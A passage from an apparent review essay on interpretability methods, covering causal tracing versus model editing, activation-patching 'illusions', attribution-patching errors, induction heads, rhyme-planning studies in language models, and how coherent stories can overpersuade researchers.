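The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

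ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Nearly all edits succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer explained a large share of that variation, probably mostly because of failures at the last layer.

The ceiling does not explain all the results. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the goal was to make the model produce the right answer from a noised prompt, the task most like causal tracing itself.

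The study refutes the assumption that an engineer can use a trace to choose which layer to edit. It also means that a successful edit at a layer does not confirm that the model stored the fact there. It does not refute the finding that middle-layer MLPs carry information about the subject. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information is during a run, whereas editing shows where a change would best alter the output. They also say tracing was useful for identifying the subject's last token, where edits work better on average.

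The original hypothesis had the same problem, because Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed throughout the middle layers, as they do, and a successful edit at one layer cannot show which layer the model was using. This is plausible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so one layer can add enough toward "Paris" to outweigh what other layers add for "Seattle".

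The relation between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words across a text instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, although three ways of locating the facts agreed with each other in both models. These correlations compare layers rather than individual facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues.

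### The same edit at random heads

As a safeguard, researchers can compare the chosen location with random ones, but the result depends on how good the edits are. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) revisited a study that had made a model more truthful by adding a direction to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The study had used probes to pick the heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch applied the same simple method to random sets of 16 heads, it often had no noticeable effect, which made the chosen heads seem special.

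They then trained the edits to favor truthful answers, rather than calculating the edits from average activity. With these stronger edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

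Editing random heads had failed at first because the simple method calculates its edit from the same activity that the probes use to choose heads. Where a probe does poorly, the calculated direction is likely to be poor too. Trained edits removed that handicap, and the evidence that truthfulness was located in the 16 chosen heads disappeared. Those heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may differ in some other way. The study covers one behavior in one 7-billion-parameter model, but one case is enough to show that an edit can be very effective even when the behavior is not localized.

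### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

An edit can create a new route to an answer because it adds something new to the model. Makelov and colleagues showed that activation patching can also create one, even though the inserted activity comes from a real run. This can happen when the experimenter patches a single direction and leaves the rest of the component alone.

Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers. It is (2, 0) when Mary's name comes first in a sentence and (−2, 0) when John's does. Later layers ignore the first number and add the second to Mary's score. The first number is disconnected, because it varies with the order of the names but cannot affect the answer. The second is dormant, because it could change the answer but is always 0. The component therefore contributes nothing to Mary's score on either kind of sentence.

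Now an experimenter patches along the diagonal, the direction that weights both numbers equally. The sum of the two numbers gives the position along the diagonal, and the first number minus the second gives the position across it. The patch copies the sum, 2, from the Mary-first run and keeps the difference, −2, from the John-first run. The result is (0, 2), the only pair with that sum and difference.

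| Copied into the John-first run | Resulting activity | Added to Mary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction only | (0, 2) | 2 |

The diagonal patch turns an unused difference into a signal that later layers use. No real sentence produces the activity (0, 2).

Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts the activity of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the name task, using pairs of sentences that differed only in which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer, here the wrong name.

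They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. This part of the residual stream lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that use their position signal.

| Patched activity | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, whole | −8% | 0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
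| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. In the residual stream, the direction kept nearly all its effect without its disconnected part, which here is the part that the name movers' queries cannot read. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect. Since the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing, its success provides little evidence about what the trained layer does.

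Makelov and colleagues used the same idea to explain why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along one direction closely approximated a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. They argue that most MLPs between two communicating components will contain such a direction, whether or not they store the fact.

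### Is it an illusion?

Makelov et al. (2023) called these results an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the label. Their own search gave almost the same results, with about 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they interpret them differently. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method ought to find.

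Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part would make good explanations fail too. They use a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x again. The third number plainly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers instead changes the hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But when they remove the disconnected part of the third number's direction and patch along what remains, the output is only 1.8, so the good direction appears to fail.

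That figure depends on the length of the direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and what remains here has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5 and passes. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote but write that it would make the failure worse. The diagonal direction also passes after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and both remainders point along it. The tiny network therefore cannot serve as evidence that the test rejects good explanations or catches bad ones, so the case has to rest on GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the three hidden numbers puts the diagonal in the role of the faithful direction.

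Wu and colleagues object that a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers shows nothing, and that the logit difference can mislead. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves without affecting behavior. In the name task, however, the model doesn't start near a tie. Removing 46.7% of its typical logit difference of 3.5 cuts the odds in favor of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, so the patch makes the model much less confident even though it rarely changes the answer.

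Counting flipped answers is also too strict a test for single components. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS separately on each head in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including the two S-inhibition heads that they agree matter most for the position signal. By the standard they apply to the MLP, those heads would also count as irrelevant.

Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. To show the illusion for facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" may have learned only to output "Rome". The name task doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from its training sentences.

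Stating the claim explicitly resolves much of the disagreement. The patch is evidence that changing activity along this direction can change GPT-2's output, but not that GPT-2 uses the direction to keep track of the names. The results from the whole-layer patch and the random weights are evidence against that second claim. The MLP might still contain two working signals that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the same would then have to hold for MLPs throughout the network.

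### When a fast estimate replaces the patch

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for millions of neurons. Researchers often use attribution patching instead. It estimates the effects of all the components together by calculating how steeply the output changes with each one's activity:

estimated effect = slope × change in activity

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant. Suppose the output is the square of a neuron's activity, and a patch raises the activity from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at the start is 2 and the activity changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

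*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have dropped it.

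Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the patch, not from the component itself. Measured through the whole network, the curvature (how fast the slope changes) was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for the whole network's curvature:

corrected effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change²

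In the squared example, the curvature is 2, so the extra term is 4 and the estimate becomes exactly 8. For a real component, the correction requires one more backward pass. The correction raised the estimate for head 4.11 to 0.404, which ranks it 12th. If the curvature changes over the course of the patch, one correction can overshoot, and splitting the patch into smaller steps helps.

The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

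| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for the name task in two of the models but barely helps with facts. Errors affect the ranking of heads less than the estimates of each head's effect. In GPT-2 small, the uncorrected method still found 19 of the top 20 heads for the name task. It is a reasonable way to choose candidates for exact patching, but a poor way to estimate how much one head contributes.

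Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half scored above the threshold, but only 36% of all estimates above it were that wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a sample of components exactly, such as 256 neurons in a layer, and uses the errors found there to adjust the other estimates, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

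Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the result of the patch. If the patch works through an artificial route, the corrected estimate still reflects the effect of that route.

### Telling a normal route from an artificial one

Researchers can quickly check for the problem in the two-number example by patching the whole component as well as the direction. If the direction changes the answer and the whole component does not, the direction may be combining a disconnected signal with a dormant one. Researchers can also check whether earlier components write to the direction and later components read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in the residual stream. They found that the S-inhibition heads write to it in normal runs, and that it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means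 identical and random directions would score about 0.03. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers send forward at that position has to pass through it.

A more general check is whether the inserted activity could occur in a normal run. It often could not, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If normal activity fills a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues measured such departures for three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders. A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but they call it "pernicious" if it switches on a pathway that normal inputs never use.

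Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from normal activity is not a good way to tell whether an insertion worked through a pathway the model does not normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an insertion pushed later activity outside its usual range. The researchers switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful insertions had depended on them. They scored each check for this dependence by how often it rated an insertion that had worked through a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that had not, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

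On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest normal activity scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, because the insertions that worked by the wrong route tended to lie closer to normal activity. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal activity varies in each direction, scored 0.82 in one test on GPT-2 and 0.32 in another on Qwen2.5-7B. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI responses, uses this distance to flag patches. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is large, although a patch that works by the normal route should also have a large effect.

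Liu and Chen propose checking later layers instead. They repeat the insertion while holding every later neuron within the range it takes in normal runs that end in the same answer. If the answer depended on abnormal activity in those layers, the model's preference for it should weaken. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the case it was designed for. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

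How the experimenter finds the insertion also matters. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that this check could detect. On the "he" and "she" task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. Penalizing abnormal later activity while training DAS reduced that share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful insertions relied on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, although the check would miss abnormal combinations of neurons that are each within range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal, and about 30% of the remaining successes on a subject-verb agreement task depended on out-of-range activity. These insertions may have worked by the wrong route, but this can't be confirmed by switching off a planted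 pathway, because an unmodified model doesn't have one.

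## Where and when a component acts

Researchers usually suspect a component before they ablate or patch it. The reason may be that it sits just before the output, is active just before the model writes a word, or formed in training just before the model gained an ability. People use the order of events as a clue to what caused what, but these are three different kinds of order, and each supports only a narrow conclusion.

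### Layers, words and training steps

In a transformer, information travels up through the layers and forward through the text. What layer 33 computes at a line break can reach layer 34 at the next word, but not layer 10. A late layer can affect an earlier one only through the model's output, because each word the model writes becomes input that every layer can use on later passes.

At any point in training, an ability cannot depend on a component that has not formed yet. But the model keeps changing, so the components that first produced the ability may not be the ones that produce it in the finished model.

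| Order | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | A later layer affecting an earlier one in the same pass | Whether the later layer uses what the earlier one wrote |
| Position in the text | A later word affecting activity at an earlier word | Whether the model uses that earlier activity or goes back to the original words |
| Training step | A component producing an ability before the component formed | Whether the component produces the ability in the finished model |

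In everyday life, people can often infer more than this from order. In *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2018) showed participants clips of devices whose parts became active at different times. Suppose A becomes active, then B, then E. In a chain, where A causes B and B causes E, this is the only possible order. In a fork, where A causes B and E separately, B could also come after E or at the same moment. A simple model that treats each structure's possible orders as equally likely gives the observed order a probability of 1 under the chain and 1/3 under the fork, so it favors the chain three to one. Participants' judgments closely fitted a model that rules out structures inconsistent with the order, then favors those in which the links take similar amounts of time.

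An attention head in layer 7 acts before one in layer 9 on every prompt, whether the first head feeds the second (a chain) or both merely read from an earlier head (a fork). The order is therefore not evidence for either explanation. Participants in experiments by Bramley and colleagues could still distinguish a chain from a fork when the order never varied, because they could see how much the delays between events varied. Layers have no such delays, so researchers have to intervene on the model, for example with path patching.

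People sometimes trust the order of events more than they should. Bramley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants watched a virus spread through a computer network several times and then inferred the network's connections. They preferred connections that matched the order of infection, even when the statistical evidence favored different ones. In other studies, participants often used timing as evidence even after the experimenters had told them to ignore it.

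### Credit for the last step

In *Crediting Causality* (1997), the psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed that people credit each event in a sequence according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome. Suppose two players each toss a coin and win if the coins match. Their chance of winning is 50% both before and after the first toss. The second toss changes it to 100% or 0%, so by this rule the second player gets all the credit or blame, although the two tosses mattered equally.

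In five later experiments with 5,507 participants, people also tended to judge that the more recent event had caused the outcome, as when they say that the last basket, not the first, won a game. But when each event was enough on its own to produce the outcome, they favored the earlier one. Spellman's rule predicts this reversal too, because the first sufficient event already raises the probability of the outcome to 100%.

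The researchers who ran these experiments instead explain both results by their finding that people tend to imagine the more recent event going differently. That change prevents the outcome if both events were needed, so the recent event looks decisive. If either event was enough, the outcome still happens, and the recent event looks irrelevant. Asking participants to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened the pattern, which Spellman's rule alone would not predict.

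*A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* extends this account to cases where one event stops another that would have prevented the outcome. The S-inhibition heads in the name circuit work somewhat like this, since they prevent attention to "John" that would have displaced "Mary".

Interpretability researchers can apply something close to Spellman's rule to a network. They convert the residual stream into word probabilities after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and look for the layer where the right answer's probability rises. Suppose the odds in favor of the right answer start at 1 to 1,000, and three successive layers each raise its logit by 3 relative to every other word. Its probability goes from 0.1% to 2%, then to 29%, then to 89%. The last layer appears to contribute more than twice as much as the second and about 30 times as much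 as the first, although all three raised the logit equally. A fourth such layer would add only 10 percentage points. Judging layers by the rise in probability therefore favors whichever layer moves the right answer ahead of the other words.

Measuring direct contributions in logits removes that distortion, but it still omits the effects that components such as the S-inhibition heads have through later components.

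Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a similar case in a 40-layer model. When a text repeats a sentence in English, French and German, a head in layer 7 attends to the matching word in the earlier language. The head doesn't always directly raise the score of the right translation, and they suspect later layers have to process its output first.

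Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, compared direct and total effects in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". To find what caused the model to write "an", they used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input through features that are rarely active. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an", and changing them changed how likely the model was to write it. That likelihood changed much less when they froze all the other features, leaving only the direct effect.

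Direct readings would therefore favor late components even if researchers had no bias of their own. Researchers may also have a psychological preference for late components, but this is only a guess, since the recency experiments did not ask anyone to judge the layers of a network. If a researcher believed that either of two heads was enough to produce an answer, the tendency found in those experiments would instead lead the researcher to favor the earlier one.

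### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known causal claim based on training time is that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, help produce in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text so far to predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

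Olsson and colleagues recognized that a third development could explain both changes. The model might have been learning to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful mechanisms. They therefore tried to move the jump. An induction head has to find a word by what came before it, which normally requires an earlier head to pass that information along. They removed this requirement by letting each head mix the keys of neighboring positions:

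new key = w × key at this position + (1 − w) × key at the previous position

The model learns the weight w, which is between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning appeared even in one-layer models, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the match in timing, but mixing keys could also help other mechanisms that use the previous word.

Ablation gave Olsson and colleagues their strongest evidence, but only in small models. In small models without MLPs, ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run ablations on their larger models, and they rated their evidence as "medium" and "correlational" for the claim that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in those models.

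In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads give models this ability, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer.

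Function vector heads are easy to confuse with induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effects attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but that several of them did not behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens.

In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt tested, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. But function vector heads typically ranked in about the top 5% to 10% by induction score, so ablating the top 20% of heads by that score would remove many function vector heads too. In their first experiment, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did.

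They then repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still hurt it considerably, and the gap widened with model size. But in the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds mattered about equally.

The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

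The few-shot comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for improving answers on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. They tested the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them, which prevents the heads from merely fitting particular tasks but doesn't remove the advantage. However, this advantage cannot explain why ablating induction heads hurt performance no more than ablating random ones.

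In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so function vector heads probably did not start the rise, even though they matter more than induction heads by the end of training. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help models develop function vector heads, and that removing induction heads during training would test this.

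Ablation still supports Olsson and colleagues' claim about induction heads in small models without MLPs, and the evidence also supports a role for these heads in how somewhat larger models use long texts. Induction heads may also have started few-shot learning, but the evidence no longer supports treating them as its main mechanism in the larger models once training is finished. Olsson and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they wrote that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training.

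### A rhyme at the line break

A claim about position in the text has a similar history. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and writing the line to end on it.

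Lindsey and colleagues traced the poem's final word back through a substitute model built from 30 million transcoder features. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model started writing the second line. They then suppressed both features and added one for "green", one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

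*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports finding features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems studied. It suggests that the transcoder may have missed some, or that the model doesn't always plan. The paper also describes its case studies as a biased sample of successes, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. Jacopin splits the original claim into three parts: that steering works at a single position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. A single effective position is not by itself evidence of planning, because a model that improvises would also have one, just before the rhyme.

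In each of the seven combinations Jacopin tested, steering was effective at only one position. In six, that was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and in the seventh it was the token before that. Steering raised the probability of the new word to 0.48 and 0.85 in two combinations, but the probability stayed below 0.01 in the other five. Steering at the line break did not change the rhyme, and features that favor the coming rhyme were no more common there than elsewhere. Jacopin reproduced the single spike in the original graph, but at a different position and without evidence of the mechanism.

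The method partly explains the spike's position. A feature added at the last token can influence the next word directly, while attention has to carry the effect of anything added earlier to that token. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects at the last token in most tests, although those effects were far smaller. Testing each position in turn therefore favors positions near the output, much as direct readings favor late layers. This makes Lindsey and colleagues' result more striking, because their effect appeared several words earlier.

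The two studies also found their features differently. Lindsey and colleagues worked back from the model's answer. Jacopin had no tools for this and instead searched for features that promote rhyming words. These features tend to act just before the output. None of the steering features was active at the last token, so "suppressing" them there added a new signal in the opposite direction instead of removing an existing one.

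### When the inserted word counts as a success

When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore ended other prompts at a line break, so that the model had to write the whole next line, and steered the model at that break. The steering counted as successful if the line's last word rhymed with the injected word.

In Gemma 2 2B, with the injected word "around", the number of successes rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 lines. But steering had made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of the 720. If such a line also ended in "around", it counted as a success even though the model had only repeated the word that the experimenter inserted. Jacopin recounted the lines under stricter rules:

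| Lines that count as successes | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Last word is in the rhyme group of "around" | 21 | 38 |
| Same, but the last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| Same, but "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Jacopin concludes that steering removed rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced. The last row does not support this, because only 17 steered lines lack the word "around", compared with 715 unsteered ones. At the unsteered rate of 2.4%, those 17 lines would contain 0.4 successes on average, so finding none is very weak evidence. The middle row is a fairer test because it can count lines that begin with "around". The rise from 17 to 23 there could easily be chance. A typical steered line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still ends in the original rhyme.

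The original 70% figure is less vulnerable to this problem, because the injected word had to come at the end of the line, and "green" did not rhyme with the first lines shown. However, the published examples leave the counting rule slightly unclear, because one line presented as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

### Storing a rhyme and writing toward it

Activation patching avoids the problem of choosing features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the word before the line break and copied all the model's activity at the line break from the first poem into the second. In Gemma 2 2B, the next line used the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The unpatched model used the second poem's own rhyme in only 28% of lines, but the test could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines.

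Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. But when Ma and Rui copied that activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B usually switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
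|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that information about the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30. Up to that point, changing the activity at the rhyme word changed the rhyme. After it, only changes at the line break had much effect. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching all five together along the path from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads never did. No single head had a measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed them.

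The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between models is large. The results independently support the idea that some models use the line break in this way. Size alone doesn't explain which models do, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the result shows only that the model stores the rhyme at the line break. It could keep the sound "-ight" there, write most of the line without using it, and retrieve it at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard for planning, requiring that an early representation of the future word influence all the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of such influence. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the line to "His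 hunger was a powerful habit".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters prepare for a rhyme earlier in the line. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model supply it again, while still steering toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the earlier words in the steered lines did little to make it more likely.

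In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "universal". But much of their steering acts on the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there changes what the model has to rhyme with, which would also redirect a model that improvises its rhymes without planning.

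In a more relevant test, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines of couplets that models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models complete them again. Although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme, all the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favored it. Planning would explain this, but a shared topic could also contribute, since a first line about the night tends to lead to a second line about light. They did find a few features in the larger Qwen-3 models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

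## Explanations that tell a coherent story

Wang and colleagues began their analysis of the name task with a list of effects, such as how much the logit difference changed when they replaced each head's contribution. They then gave the heads role labels and an order, which turned the list into a story in which some heads detect the repeated name, others direct the name movers' attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

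The labels and the order add claims missing from the list. "S-inhibition head" describes a job and implies that a later head would go wrong if nothing did that job. The order leads readers to expect that each stage supplies what the next one needs, even where nobody has worked out how, as with the circuit's induction heads.

A label can also satisfy people without explaining anything. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) cites research in which people preferred explanations that added a vacuous label for the phenomenon. The label "name mover" is not vacuous, because researchers can use it to predict what the head will output for names not yet used in the experiment, and Wang and colleagues tested that prediction.

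Coherence is still some evidence for an explanation, since the parts of a true mechanism have to fit together. If one head passes a signal to another, the second must read from a direction the first writes to. Makelov and colleagues checked this for the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and found that it held.

A story's coherence is much weaker evidence if a researcher kept revising the story until it fitted. Suppose one in ten false stories about a network is coherent. A researcher who tries ten unrelated false stories then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that is coherent. Detail makes a story more convincing, but it also adds more ways to be wrong. The name circuit has seven groups of heads, each with a role label. If each label had an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be a 48% chance that all seven were right. The real figure could be higher,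 because evidence for one label often supports neighboring labels too.

### Jurors and the order of evidence

Psychologists have studied how coherent accounts persuade people acting as jurors. Trial evidence arrives one witness at a time, rarely in the order events happened. According to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors assemble the evidence into a narrative of causes and intentions, then choose the verdict that best fits it. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* lists five things that make jurors confident in a story. Each has a rough counterpart in the explanation of the name task.

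| What jurors look for | Counterpart in the name task |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the evidence | The circuit on its own keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | Some group of heads carries out every step, though the account leaves out the MLPs |
| Consistency | The name movers read what the S-inhibition heads write |
| Plausibility | A person would solve the task in the same way |
| Uniqueness | Doubtful, since a circuit half the size reproduces the output better |

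Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too much weight to consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. In an interpretability paper, the closest thing to a witness's credibility is how thoroughly the researchers tested the label they gave each component's role. Readers can easily overlook this once the labels form a story.

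The evidence for the model comes partly from two experiments based on the real trial of a man called Johnson, who had killed a man called Caldwell. The prosecution called it murder and the defense called it self-defense. OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes how Pennington and Hastie turned the case into 119 statements. Some belonged to the prosecution's story, some to the defense's, and others to both or neither. In the first experiment, participants read the statements, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. Participants who had voted not guilty did the same with the defense's story.

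This result can't show whether the story led to the verdict or the verdict shaped the memory. The second experiment therefore changed how easily participants could build each story. It presented each side's statements either in story order, which followed the events, or in witness order, which was close to the order of testimony at the original trial. The two most extreme combinations gave these results:

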